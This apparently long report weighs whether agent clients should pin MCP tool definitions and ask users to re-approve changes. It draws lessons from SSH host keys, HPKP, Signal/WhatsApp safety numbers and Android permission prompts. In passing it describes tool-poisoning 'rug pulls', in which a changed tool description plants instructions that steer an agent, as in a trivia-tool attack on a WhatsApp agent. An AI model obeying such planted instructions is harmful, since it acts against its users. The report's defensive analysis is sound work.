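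Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack would do. If catching one attack takes 2,450 hours, the attack has to do harm equal to more than 14 months of full-time work, or about $120,000 at $50 an hour. If an attack wasted only 40 hours, the same prompts would be justified only if about one change in 160 were malicious, which seems very unlikely. But for an agent that can reach a company's source code or customer records, prompting could be worthwhile even if only one change in 10,000 were malicious.

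When deciding whether to ask about a changed tool, a client should consider everything the agent can reach, because even a tool with little power of its own can do harm through another, as the fact-of-the-day tool did. A person whose agent can only check the weather and look up train times has little to gain from re-approval prompts. If that person adds a tool that can send email, changes to the weather tool become worth checking too.

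A rule for skipping prompts reduces reading time per attack caught only if it skips a larger share of harmless changes than of malicious ones. SchemaCaps would show users about a third of the changes that full pinning does. If every attack were among that third, reading time per attack caught would fall from 2,450 hours to about 790. If only a third of attacks were among the changes shown, it would stay at 2,450 hours, and users would never see a prompt for the other two thirds of attacks. If attackers put all of their instructions in descriptions, which SchemaCaps ignores, its prompts would catch nothing.

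Shared review improves the result more dependably. Suppose a security engineer spends an hour on every change and recognises half of the attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, each catch takes 20,000 hours, far more than 2,450, but if 500 colleagues use the same tools, it protects all of them. That works out to 40 hours of review per person protected, which would be worthwhile if the attack would have made each of them lose a little more than a week's work.

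The calculation leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of re-approval. Users who refuse a harmless update lose a working tool, and a prompt interrupts their work even if they don't read it. But one user's report can protect others, and attackers may not attempt a rug pull if they expect someone to see the new text. Deterrence would also make malicious changes rarer, so prompts could look wasteful because they were preventing attacks.

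## What people do when an SSH or messaging key changes

SSH users have relied on pinned keys since the 1990s and regularly have to decide what to do when one changes. Their experience is the closest long-running precedent for re-approving changed tools, but researchers have studied it little.

### Two different prompts

Every SSH server has a host key, with a private half that stays on the server and a public half that it sends to clients. The server proves its identity with a signature that only the private half can produce. This works only if the client already knows the right public key. Otherwise, an attacker on the network can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by presenting their own key, passing the traffic on to the real server, and reading or altering all of it.

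*The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the standard for SSH, describes two ways for a client to verify a server's key. The client can keep its own list of servers and their keys, or it can trust a central authority that certifies keys. No such authority covered ordinary servers, so the standard lets clients accept a key unchecked the first time they connect. Ylonen and Lonvick acknowledge the risk but argue that a more secure system does no good if people find it too difficult to use.

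OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, keeps its list in a file called `known_hosts`. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, distinguish three possible results when it checks a server's key:

| What the client finds in `known_hosts` | What it does by default |
|---|---|
| The same key | Connects without asking |
| No key for this server | Shows the new key's fingerprint and asks whether to continue |
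| A different key for this server | Shows a large warning and refuses to connect |

A fingerprint is a hash of the key, written as a string of letters and digits. When first connecting to a server, the user should get the correct fingerprint some other way, for example by phoning the server's administrator, and compare it with the one shown. But the user can also type "yes" without checking.

When a server's key has changed, SSH displays a warning that someone could be eavesdropping, or that the key may simply have changed, and then ends the connection without asking whether to continue. To reconnect, the user has to delete the old key from `known_hosts` and try again, which brings up the first-contact question. This stricter treatment makes sense because a missing record is normal with a new server, whereas a mismatch means something has changed since the last successful connection.

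Users can switch off the refusal so that the client connects even if the key has changed, according to Linux Audit's *SSH StrictHostKeyChecking option*. The copy of the OpenSSH manual in *jcs's openbsd hax* explains that OpenSSH still disables password login in this case, so that an impostor can't collect the user's password.

SSH's default response to a changed server key is stricter than a prompt with an "Approve" button but milder than a hard failure such as HPKP's, because the user can still override it. Overriding it takes some effort but doesn't require checking the new key. The user can remove the old key with a single command, `ssh-keygen -R` followed by the server's name, whether or not the new one is genuine.

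### What Gutmann found

For *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, Gutmann (2011) originally planned an experiment on "fuzzy fingerprints", an attack in which the attacker generates keys until one has a fingerprint close enough to the real one to fool someone who only glances at it. Gutmann asked to run the test on the servers of two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users.

Gutmann first wanted to know how often users checked a completely different key, so he asked the support staff how many users had phoned or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key after it changed. The staff couldn't recall a case or find a record of one. He dropped the experiment because the rate for similar fingerprints couldn't be lower than zero.

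This is good evidence that users in these organisations hardly ever contacted support about a changed key. If 2,000 of them had each seen one warning and 1% had called, the staff would have had about 20 calls to remember. The scarcity of calls weakens the argument that re-approval protects everyone as long as a few alert users report an attack, because even several thousand people who know computers well may not include any such users.

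But Gutmann didn't observe any users, and he didn't find out how many people saw a warning or whether any of the key changes was an attack. Some users may have given up at the warning, asked a colleague, or compared the fingerprint with one on an internal web page. If the organisations announced key changes in advance, users had little reason to call. When a contributor to a mailing list wished for a study of whether people check fingerprints, Gutmann (2014), in *Let's run a usability study*, replied that his article had already settled the question. The article supports a narrower claim about calls and emails to two support desks.

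Later authors have added little evidence. In *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, Ylonen (2019) writes that users don't understand warnings about changed keys, but he bases this on Gutmann and on his own experience with large companies. Neef and Wisiol still call the evidence that users accept fraudulent keys anecdotal.

Gutmann also describes an attack that avoids the changed-key warning. At the time, SSH had two versions, which used different keys. An attacker's program could claim to support only the version that the user had not used with that server. The client then had no stored key to compare, so it showed the mild first-contact prompt instead of the severe warning. A malicious tool server could similarly remove an approved tool and offer a new one under another name. A client that warns sternly about changed tools but accepts new ones easily would be vulnerable to this.

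### When keys change all the time

Ylonen, who created SSH, thinks trust on first use works well for small groups of technically skilled users whose servers seldom change. He writes that it has broken down in large companies. A company with 100,000 servers may easily reinstall 2,000 of them a day, and a reinstalled server typically gets a new host key. At that rate, an administrator who regularly used 20 such servers would see about 12 changed keys a month, unless the company distributed the new keys another way. That is half the rate estimated above for re-approval prompts with ten average MCP servers, but each SSH warning stops the administrator's work until they deal with it.

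Ylonen notes that refusing all changed keys can lock people out of reinstalled servers and interrupt business processes. One technically skilled organisation he encountered used the same host key on 30,000 machines. This avoids many mismatches, but a thief who copies the key from one machine can impersonate all the others.

Some users respond by turning the check off. In the mailing-list discussion *SSH host key rotation* (Kadel-Garcia, 2024), another user had trouble with an old `known_hosts` entry for a server's IP address. Kadel-Garcia replied that networks often give one machine's old address to another, and that this is why "so many people disable known_hosts entirely". This is one practitioner's impression, but it matches what Claude Code's users did when they got too many permission prompts.

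Warnings can also discourage changes that would improve security. Miller (2020), an OpenSSH developer, argues in *Future deprecation of ssh-rsa* that servers kept weak key types too long because SSH had no smooth way to replace them. If every edit to a tool's description interrupted its users, developers might similarly put off correcting misleading descriptions.

### GitHub's new key in March 2023

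GitHub, which lets users send and fetch code over SSH, replaced one of its host keys at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March 2023. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the key's private half had briefly been visible in a public repository, but GitHub had no reason to think anyone had abused it.

Users who relied on this RSA key got the changed-key warning and could not connect. Users of GitHub's two other types of key noticed nothing. GitHub published the new fingerprint on its website, along with commands for removing the old key and installing the new one. People could check the key without phoning anyone, because browsers verify GitHub's website independently of SSH.

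Some people did check whether the change was genuine. On a Perl developers' mailing list, Dave Mitchell wrote that he could "fix" the problem by deleting the old key, but asked whether GitHub had really changed it or he was seeing an attack. Mottram (2023), in *github changed ssh key?*, confirmed the change and sent him a link to GitHub's announcement. On another list, Laurentiu (2023), in *GitHub changed their RSA SSH host key*, advised contributors to remove the old key, reconnect, and accept the new one only after comparing its fingerprint with GitHub's list.

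These examples show that Gutmann's figure of zero doesn't hold everywhere, but people who delete a key without checking it have no reason to write to a mailing list. GitHub didn't report in its announcement how many users saw the warning, and it couldn't have known how many compared fingerprints, because users do that on their own screens.

Many of the clients that refused the new key were running unattended. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), another mailing-list thread, one developer reported getting more than 100 emails about failed jobs from an automated build system. Administrators often fixed the problem for everyone who depended on such machines. Flying Circus (2023), a hosting company, searched all of its customers' virtual machines for the old key and planned to replace it. Wikimedia's *Github has changed their ssh RSA host key on 2023-03-23* records that its engineers changed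 one line in their central configuration. A few people who had read the announcement thus decided for many machines, much as an administrator can for MCP tools.

The pin also gave the wrong signal in this case. Someone who had copied the leaked private key could have impersonated GitHub to any client that still had the old public key saved, without triggering a warning. The genuine GitHub did trigger one, because its key was new. Pinned tool definitions can mislead in the same way, by triggering a warning when a server's operator corrects a description but not when an attacker takes over another server and leaves its description unchanged.

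### How SSH's developers tried to avoid needless warnings

SSH has three main ways to let a server change its key without alarming users. All of them let the client verify the new key without the user's help.

**Host certificates** use the central authority that the 2006 standard described. An organisation signs its servers' host keys, and clients store only the organisation's public key. When an administrator reinstalls a server and signs its new key, clients accept the key without a warning. Ylonen reports that some financial institutions have used certificates successfully, but others found the management tools too expensive. He hadn't seen OpenSSH's own certificate format widely used, mostly because good tools for issuing and distributing the certificates were lacking. Miller (2015), in *Key rotation in OpenSSH 6.8+*, considers certificates mostly useful within an organisation. Someone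 who connects to servers run by many parties would need to trust an authority for each party.

**Keys in DNS** could work between strangers. A server's owner can publish the fingerprint of its host key in DNS, the internet's directory for translating names such as github.com into numerical addresses. The client looks up the fingerprint and makes the comparison that people tend to skip. But an attacker who can intercept the SSH connection may also be able to forge the DNS answer, so the owner has to protect it with DNSSEC, a system of signatures for DNS records.

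Few owners do all this. Neef and Wisiol looked up a list of one million popular domains and received valid answers for 953,147. Only 105 published SSH fingerprints, and only 28 had fingerprints that matched the server and were protected by DNSSEC. They then scanned more than 500 million other names and again found fingerprints for about 1 in 10,000. Organisations may use such records more on internal networks, which outsiders can't scan.

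Hennig, Neef and Mayer later reported in *Fix it* that they had found fingerprints for 0.04% of 26.5 million German subdomains. They could check 3,267 of these against a running server, and half were insecure because the fingerprints didn't match or DNSSEC was missing. When they notified 518 domain owners of such faults, only 27% fixed them. Users also have to turn on fingerprint checking themselves. APNIC's *Improving SSH's security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022) points out that OpenSSH has supported it for many years but leaves it off by default.

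**Announcing new keys over a trusted connection** requires the least from users. Miller added this feature to OpenSSH in 2015 and describes the current version in a proposed standard, Miller (2026), in *Host key update mechanism for SSH*. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a new key but keeps using the old one for a while.
2. A client connects and verifies the server with the old key, as usual.
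3. The server sends the client a list of all its keys, including the new one.
4. The client asks the server to prove that it holds the private half of each key the client hasn't seen before.
5. The client adds the new key to `known_hosts`.
6. When enough clients have had time to connect, the operator removes the old key.

Users who connect during the transition never see a warning. Miller's first design left out the proof in step 4, and the security researcher Jann Horn pointed out that this would have let a malicious server list another server's public key as its own. The malicious server could then have forwarded the user's next connection to that other server, and the user's commands would have run on the wrong machine.

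*Host key update mechanism for SSH* lists GitHub among the services that support the feature. Gradual replacement is a poor response to a leaked key, however, because during the transition a thief with the old key could pose as the server and announce their own keys, which clients would then store. Miller writes that keys learned this way are never more trustworthy than the key that secured the connection. In 2015, he had suggested that operators prepare for emergencies by announcing reserve keys whose private halves they kept offline, for example in a safe. The fix for Horn's attack made this harder, because the server now needs those private keys at hand to prove to the client that it holds them.

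*How to rotate OpenSSH keys*, a guide written after GitHub replaced its key, notes that OpenSSH clients have the feature on by default. That is probably why it has spread more easily than fingerprints in DNS. The operator has to add a key and wait, but the user doesn't have to do anything.

### Changed keys in Signal and WhatsApp

People who have never heard of host keys face the same problem in encrypted messaging apps. In Signal and WhatsApp, each user's phone holds a private key, and the company's server gives a sender's app each contact's public key. A hacker or a dishonest company could make the server supply a false key and then read the messages. To rule this out, two contacts can compare a 60-digit number that their apps compute from both people's keys, or scan it as a QR code. Signal calls this number a safety number, and WhatsApp calls it a security code.

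The number changes when a contact reinstalls the app or sets it up on a new phone, so almost all changes are harmless. Both apps respond much more mildly than OpenSSH does. Signal puts a notice in the conversation, and it asks for confirmation before sending a message only if the user had marked the contact as verified. When WhatsApp introduced its notices, users had to switch them on. Neither company wanted people to lose contact with friends who got a new phone, but a notice that people can ignore does less to stop an attack.

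Researchers have tested messaging users more directly than SSH users. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder and colleagues (2016) examined whether people could detect and stop a man-in-the-middle attack on Signal. Most participants failed to compare keys correctly with the person they were messaging, partly because the app was hard to use and partly because they didn't understand what the comparison was for.

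In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour and colleagues (2017) had 36 pairs of people use WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. When the researchers told participants only about possible threats, an average of 14% found and completed the comparison of encryption keys. When they also explained why the comparison mattered, 79% did, although it took them a long time. The participants had a partner ready to help and researchers waiting for them to finish, so far fewer people would probably make the effort when a notice appears during an ordinary chat.

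In 2023, WhatsApp began to automate the check using key transparency, and Apple introduced a similar system for iMessage. Each company keeps a record of every user's public keys in a form that lets others detect whether old entries have been altered or removed. An app can then check that the key it received for a contact is the one on record. This makes it hard for a server to give one person a false key while everyone else sees the real one. Key transparency doesn't help if a thief takes over someone's phone number and registers a new phone, because the thief's key then enters the record in the normal way.

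### What carries over to tool definitions

An honest server's new key fingerprint looks just as random as an attacker's, so users can't tell them apart without a trustworthy copy for comparison. But a changed tool description can reveal an attack on its own, as the one in the WhatsApp attack would have. Gutmann's result is therefore too pessimistic a forecast for re-approval, at least for obvious attacks and for people who read the prompt.

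The repairs to SSH are of limited help for tools. Certificates, DNS records and announcements over a trusted connection all let users check whether a new key belongs to the same server as before. That is what SSH users need to know, but it doesn't help against a rug pull, where the attacker runs the same server as before.

SSH users also have better sources to check when they are unsure. An employee can ask the administrator who reinstalled the server, and GitHub's users could check its website. Someone who has installed a little-known MCP server at home may be able to ask only its developer. The developer can rule out tampering by an outsider, but can't be relied on for an honest answer if the developer planted the harmful instruction.

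## Why browsers abandoned HPKP

An SSH user who meets a changed key can delete the old one and reconnect. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) pinned keys for websites but gave users no such option. Chrome added support for it in October 2014 and Firefox in January 2015, and both dropped it within about five years. But an earlier form of pinning, which both browsers kept, had exposed an attack on Google's users.

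### The attack that pinning exposed

Unlike ordinary SSH servers, websites have central organisations, called certificate authorities, that browsers trust to confirm who controls a site. A certificate authority signs a certificate that links the site's name to its public key. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities' keys, and any of these authorities can issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who hacks, deceives or pressures just one of them can therefore impersonate a site without causing a warning.

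This happened in 2011, when attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and created fraudulent certificates. The security company F-Secure reported that DigiNotar dated the break-in to 19 July. On 29 August, Google announced in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that someone had used a DigiNotar certificate to get between Google and its users, mainly in Iran. Chrome users were protected because the browser had detected the fraudulent certificate.

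Chrome could do so because Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into the browser, and DigiNotar's was not among them. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which protected people whose browsers had no pins. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), the built-in pins also helped find a certificate that another certificate authority, TURKTRUST, issued by mistake in 2012. Kranch and Bonneau write in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* that Chrome's pins led to the detection of most of the serious failures by certificate authorities known since 2011, and that many earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

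These cases show that a pin can reveal an attack that every other check misses, and that an alarm in one browser can help the users of all the others. But Google's pins had an unusual advantage, because Google ran the websites, made the browser and knew which keys it would use. A reader commented on Google's announcement that Certificate Patrol, a Firefox extension that warns of changed certificates, had raised many warnings about Google's sites for weeks. The reader suspected that Google had different certificates on different servers, but nobody established whether any of the warnings came from an attack. A client that pins tool definitions at first use is closer to Certificate Patrol than to Chrome, because it can detect that a definition has changed but not whether the publisher intended the change.

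Even sites with built-in pins could still be attacked. Kranch and Bonneau found that five of the nine non-Google sites with pins in Chrome loaded scripts or similar content from unpinned addresses. An attacker with a false certificate for one of those addresses could have taken over the pinned page. Agents have the same weakness if a client pins only the tools that seem important. In the WhatsApp attack, pinning the genuine WhatsApp server would not have helped, because the attacker changed the trivia tool.

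### How HPKP let any site set pins

Few organisations could get their keys into a browser. In November 2014, Kranch and Bonneau counted four companies that used Chrome's built-in pins (Google, Facebook, Twitter and Dropbox) and a few other projects such as Tor. According to Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016), maintaining the list of built-in pins was slow, manual work that could not scale to the whole web.

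HPKP let each site set its own pins. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, the published standard, describe this procedure:

1. The site sends the browser a header, a line of technical information that accompanies a web page. It contains SHA-256 hashes of at least two public keys and a lifetime in seconds.
2. The browser checks that at least one hash matches a key in the site's certificate chain. The chain consists of the site's own certificate and those of the authorities that vouch for it.
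3. The browser also checks that at least one hash matches nothing in the chain. This is the backup pin, for a spare key that the operator should keep offline in case the main one is lost or stolen.
4. If both checks succeed, the browser stores the hashes. Each later visit replaces them with the ones in the latest header and restarts the lifetime.
5. At every new connection, the browser compares the stored hashes with the keys in the chain. If none matches, it ends the connection.

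The browser connects only if the hash of at least one key in the certificate chain matches a stored hash.

This is trust on first use, so an attacker who intercepts the first visit can pin their own keys. A mismatch is a hard failure, or a "non-recoverable error" in the standard's terms. Evans and colleagues advised browser makers to let users clear stored pins, but Firefox had no convenient way to do so. One user, quoted in Mozilla's *add user interface for hpkp (http public key pinning)*, had to edit one of the browser's internal files by hand.

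Site operators had to choose which keys to pin and for how long. A site that pins an authority's key can easily get a new certificate from that authority, but so can an attacker who deceives the authority. A site that pins only its own keys doesn't have to trust any authority, but if it loses those keys, browsers that have stored the pins will refuse to connect until the pins expire. A long lifetime protects people who visit rarely, but it also prolongs the damage from a mistake. Evans and colleagues suggested that browsers cap the lifetime at around 60 days.

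Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning*, based on a survey from March 2016, describes how three sites made this choice:

| Site | Keys pinned | Lifetime | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Keys of two authorities | 5 minutes | Protects only people who visited in the last five minutes |
| Mozilla's support site | Two keys of one authority | 15 days | Visitors locked out for up to 15 days if that authority can't issue a certificate |
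| Pixabay | Two keys of its own | 1 year | Visitors locked out for up to a year if it loses both keys |

GitHub was the busiest site to use HPKP, and it chose a lifetime so short that Netcraft called the protection practically toothless.

### How Smashing Magazine locked out its readers

Smashing Magazine, a website about web design, pinned three keys for a year. In October 2016 its certificate was about to expire, so its staff created a new key and got a certificate for it. They replaced one of the three hashes in the header with the new key's hash, then put the new header and certificate online together. Biilmann describes what happened next in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*.

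Returning visitors' browsers had stored pins for the old key and two others, but the site now used a new key that wasn't among them, so the browsers refused to connect. The site's new header listed the new key, but browsers check stored pins before requesting a page, so they never received that header. From 21 to 25 October, most returning visitors with a modern browser couldn't read the site. First-time visitors had no stored pins and could read it normally.

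The staff couldn't go back to the old certificate because it had expired. The site had also pinned keys B and C, at least one of which should have been a backup, but the new certificate used neither, and Biilmann doesn't explain why. Because HPKP pins keys rather than certificates, a site that still has key A can recover by asking an authority for a new certificate for that key. A site that has lost every pinned key can only wait for the pins to expire. Helme reports in *I'm giving up on HPKP* that people call this "HPKP suicide".

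The staff could have avoided the problem by adding D to the header while the site still used A. Browsers that visited after that would have stored D as well, and the old pins in other browsers would have expired within their one-year lifetime. After that year, every browser with pins for the site would have accepted D. But the staff would have had to create the new key a year before they needed it.

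Biilmann concluded that HPKP is never worthwhile for a site that just publishes articles, because an outage threatens such a site much more than a sophisticated impersonation does. Banks and sites for whistleblowers might decide differently.

### Why browser makers gave up on it

Hardly any sites used HPKP. In November 2014, when the standard was still a draft, Kranch and Bonneau found that 18 of the million most popular sites tried to set pins and 12 did so correctly. In March 2016, Netcraft found that 0.09% of certificates were served with the header, and that more than a quarter of the sites sending it had made mistakes that disabled it. Helme found it on 375 of the top million sites in August 2016. APNIC's *Mission accomplished?* (2017) reports a scan of 300 million domains, of which 0.02% used HPKP.

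Use grew about twentyfold, from 18 sites to 375. *Measuring Rapid Growth HSTS and HPKP Deployments* also found much wider use of HPKP and a related header, HSTS, than Kranch and Bonneau had. But 375 sites in a million is only about 1 in 2,700.

On 27 October 2017, Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, announced that Chrome's developers wanted to remove HPKP. Palmer and Sleevi, two of the standard's three authors, were both listed as engineers on the proposal. Besides low adoption, the announcement gave three reasons:

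- **Pins that stay valid are hard to choose.** Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust, and authorities change how they issue certificates. A site's operator controls neither. Even Yahoo, which had pins built into Chrome, had recently needed to update them because of changes at two authorities, and Sleevi said that they might otherwise have broken.
- **Sites can lock out their own visitors**, as Smashing Magazine did.
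- **Attackers can set hostile pins.** Someone who obtains a false certificate, or briefly takes over a site, can send visitors a header that pins the attacker's keys. When the owner regains control, those visitors' browsers refuse the genuine site, and the attacker can demand a ransom for the key. This can happen to sites that have never used HPKP, although Palmer knew of no case.

An Apple developer replied that Safari had never supported the header because it was "too much of a footgun", programmers' slang for a feature that people can easily harm themselves with. Microsoft's Edge didn't support it either.

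Several people objected to the plan. One argued that two years was too short a trial because a new security standard might need ten or fifteen years to catch on. Another thought low adoption was a poor reason to remove HPKP, since it was meant for the few sites with a special need for confidentiality. Palmer answered that site operators had already chosen not to use it and that "People don't want to brick their sites."

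The adoption figures alone don't prove Palmer right, since Netcraft thought many operators had never heard of HPKP. However, the scan that APNIC reports found HSTS on 3.5% of domains, 175 times as many as HPKP. HSTS is also a header, but it tells browsers to use only encrypted connections, which a site can provide with any valid certificate. Across all the measures in the scan, sites tended to adopt those that took little effort and were unlikely to cause outages. HSTS is older and more browsers supported it, which probably explains part of the gap, but fear of lockouts plausibly explains much of the rest.

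Google's developers first planned to remove HPKP in Chrome 67, in May 2018. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* announced a delay to version 69, and Google removed HPKP in version 72, in January 2019.

The developer dbaron had pointed out in *consider removal of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* that once Chrome ignored the header, a site's pinning mistakes would cause errors only in Firefox. In November 2019, some Firefox users could not open databreaches.net, a site that set pins. A participant in the same discussion complained that people who run into such errors blame Firefox and recommend another browser.

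Later that month, Mozilla switched HPKP off in the test version of Firefox 72. Keeler (2019) explained in *intent to unship* that few sites had adopted it, largely because it was "too dangerous to use". Mozilla had hesitated to remove it partly because any site could use HPKP, while built-in pins favour a few chosen sites. Mozilla deleted the remaining code in Firefox 78.

Sites had to be careful even when they stopped using HPKP. In March 2020, weasel proposed in *drop http public key pinning* that the Tor Project stop using HPKP in two stages, first getting regular visitors' browsers to drop their stored pins.

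### How Certificate Transparency replaced it

Certificate Transparency doesn't try to tell each visitor's browser which keys to expect. It makes certificates public, so that a site's owner can discover a false one:

1. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. The certificate usually carries proof that it is in a log, and the browser checks this proof.
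3. The site's owner, or a monitoring service, watches the logs for certificates that the owner never requested.
4. If one appears, the owner asks the authority to revoke it. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that misbehaves.

Google set April 2018 as the date when Chrome would start requiring all new certificates to appear in public Certificate Transparency logs. Chrome would then reject a false certificate that wasn't logged, and if an attacker did log one, the site's owner might notice it.

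The system spread quickly because most site owners don't need to do anything. Owners who ignore the logs don't lock anyone out. APNIC reports a scan that found the system on more than 10% of domains in 2017. By then, the system had already revealed improper certificates from several authorities, including Symantec.

Such an owner is also unlikely to find out about an attack, because many small sites, unlike big ones, have nobody watching the Certificate Transparency logs. Critics of Chrome's decision argued that Certificate Transparency detects a false certificate only after someone has issued it, whereas a pin stops the connection. The attacker can use the certificate until the owner notices it and contacts the authority, and the revocation reaches browsers. Browser makers chose Certificate Transparency over HPKP, accepting that some attacks would succeed before anyone detected them in return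 for far fewer accidental lockouts.

Chrome and Firefox did keep their built-in pins. The Apple developer explained that Safari's built-in list doesn't have the header's problem because Apple can update it separately. A browser's maker can correct a wrong built-in pin for everyone, but Smashing Magazine had no way to reach the browsers that refused to connect to it.

### How HPKP differs from re-approval

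HPKP gave users nothing to click, so its failure doesn't support the critics of re-approval who say people approve changes reflexively. Palmer warned that false pinning errors could cause "error fatigue", but gave no measurements. Users who met such an error could only stay off the site, change browsers or find an obscure setting. In Firefox, the setting that got people past a faulty pin also turned off the built-in pins. This fits the critics' other worry, that people disable a protection that gets in their way, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

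The table compares HPKP with a client that pins tool definitions and asks the user about changes.

| | HPKP | Re-approval of a changed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pin? | The website's operator | The client, when the user approves a definition |
| What does a mismatch break? | The entire site, for anyone whose browser holds the old pins | One tool, until the user accepts the change |
| Who can recover? | The operator, if it still has a pinned key | The user or an administrator |
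| Can the publisher lock users out? | Yes, until the pins expire | Not if the user can accept the new definition |

The most important difference is who sets the pin. A site that used HPKP promised to keep using at least one of the listed keys for a certain time. If the browser received a different key during that time, either the site had made a mistake or someone was attacking, so the browser had a reason to refuse the connection. A tool's publisher makes no such promise and may have a good reason to change the definition the next day, so a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an attack.

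HPKP is evidence against blocking every changed tool instead of asking for re-approval, which a designer might consider out of worry that people will approve changes carelessly. Websites could keep the same key when they renewed a certificate, yet some still couldn't manage their changes safely. Tool definitions change far more often, so a client that blocked every change with no override would soon make many servers useless.

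A re-approval prompt can also become a hard failure by accident when nobody is there to answer it. If an agent runs overnight, a withheld tool stays unavailable until someone returns, much as automated jobs failed when GitHub changed its SSH key. People who rely on unattended agents need another way to handle changed tool definitions, such as review by an administrator.

Some stricter designs for tools come closer to HPKP. ETDI clients reject wrongly signed definitions, so a provider that lost its signing key could lock out its own users unless clients had a safe way to get the new key. ChatGPT's frozen copies for organisations can also leave users with a broken tool, but an administrator can repair it for everyone, which makes these copies closer to the built-in pins that browsers kept.

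Re-approval also has a milder version of HPKP's hostile pinning problem. If an attacker controls a server when the user first connects, the client may pin the attacker's definition and then warn the user when the owner restores the legitimate one. The user can accept the legitimate definition, whereas hostile HPKP pins would have blocked the legitimate site until they expired. By then, however, the agent may have followed the attacker's instructions for weeks.

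## What repeated permission requests on phones and in browsers achieved

HPKP gave users no say when a website's key changed, but phones and browsers ask people what an app or a browser extension (a small program added to a browser) may do. They have tried asking at installation, when an update needs more access, when the program first uses its access, and later, as a reminder. A re-approval prompt for a changed tool is most like a request at an update.

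### Requests at installation

Until 2015, Android, Google's phone operating system, showed people a list of permissions before they installed an app, and they could accept the entire list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, examined whether people noticed, understood and acted on the list. They surveyed 308 Android users, then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones without telling them the study was about security.

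At the time, about 90% of apps showed a list of permissions. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of the ten who knew about it but didn't look said they used to read it.

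Few people understood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 respondents answered three multiple-choice questions correctly, although an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. The researchers also asked the 25 participants whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Some thought an app could send texts because it had internet access. To know that it couldn't, they would have had to know that Android has a separate permission for texts. Someone who reviews a tool's input schema has a similar problem, because a missing `shell` argument reassures only a reader who knows that a tool might have one.

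Still, five of the 25 had noticed permissions before and understood them fairly well. Five participants could also describe an app they had rejected because of its permissions, such as a social networking app that might have posted the person's exact location. Two of these five understood permissions very poorly, so people sometimes refuse a request without understanding it.

Felt and colleagues suggested that the careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. Of the 25 participants, 22 read reviews before installing an app, and six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. This somewhat supports the argument that one alert user can protect many, if the others see the report before they decide. App stores allow this by showing reviews where people choose apps. A re-approval prompt would need something similar, such as a notice that other users had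 reported the change.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured how people's responses to permission requests changed over time. They asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays. The apps came from a store that the researchers secretly controlled but described as independent and possibly unsafe. The store showed each app's permissions before installation.

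The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or selling web-browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. They could easily refuse an app because they could choose another of the ten offered that day.

The 102 students in the analysis each saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, or about 71 in total. More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while for the other 47 its appearance changed each time, with different colours, symbols and animations.

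| Share of forbidden requests refused | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Appearance kept changing | 87% | 76% |

Students in both groups became less careful, even though they knew exactly what to refuse and saw forbidden requests often. Some may have relaxed because they had installed a forbidden app and nothing bad had happened. But that should have affected both groups about equally, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence of habituation.

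In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted, a student who had already seen *n* identical warnings refused a forbidden request with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^−(2.08 − 0.027*n*)).

This formula gives 89% at the start, 81% after 24 warnings and 54% after 71. By the estimates above, someone with ten average MCP servers would see 24 re-approval prompts in a month, and someone with ten third-party servers would see 69. Their attention should decline more slowly than the formula implies if the prompts are further apart, because students did better after a day or more without a warning and the formula leaves out this recovery.

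The experiment measured whether participants noticed items on a list they knew, not whether they could judge for themselves what to refuse. Nobody can give users a list of sentences to refuse in a tool description, so fewer than 87% might recognise a harmful sentence even at the start.

Vance and colleagues also cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog repeatedly and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed immediately. When Anthropic also changed the text of a familiar prompt, a similar share of its testers, 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. In another of Bravo-Lillo's experiments, the share of people who noticed a change fell to a third when the dialog was shown more often. Client makers therefore have good reason to make re-approval prompts look different from the command prompts that users see all day.

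### How Android stopped asking about most updates

When an app update added a sensitive permission, early versions of Android asked users to approve it and didn't install the update unless they did. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, write that users either approved without considering the consequences or stayed on the old version, which developers then had to keep supporting. Most developers adapted by requesting more permissions in the first release than the app needed, so that they could use them later without another prompt.

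In 2014, Google's Play store sorted app permissions into 13 groups. Once a user had accepted one permission in a group, an update could add others from that group without asking. SecurityWeek reports that Google wanted to simplify installation and help people make informed decisions. Many users objected, and Threatpost reported that some on Reddit called the change "stupid" and "dangerous". New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner gave the example of a camera app that could be updated to listen through the microphone, because the camera and microphone permissions were in the same group.

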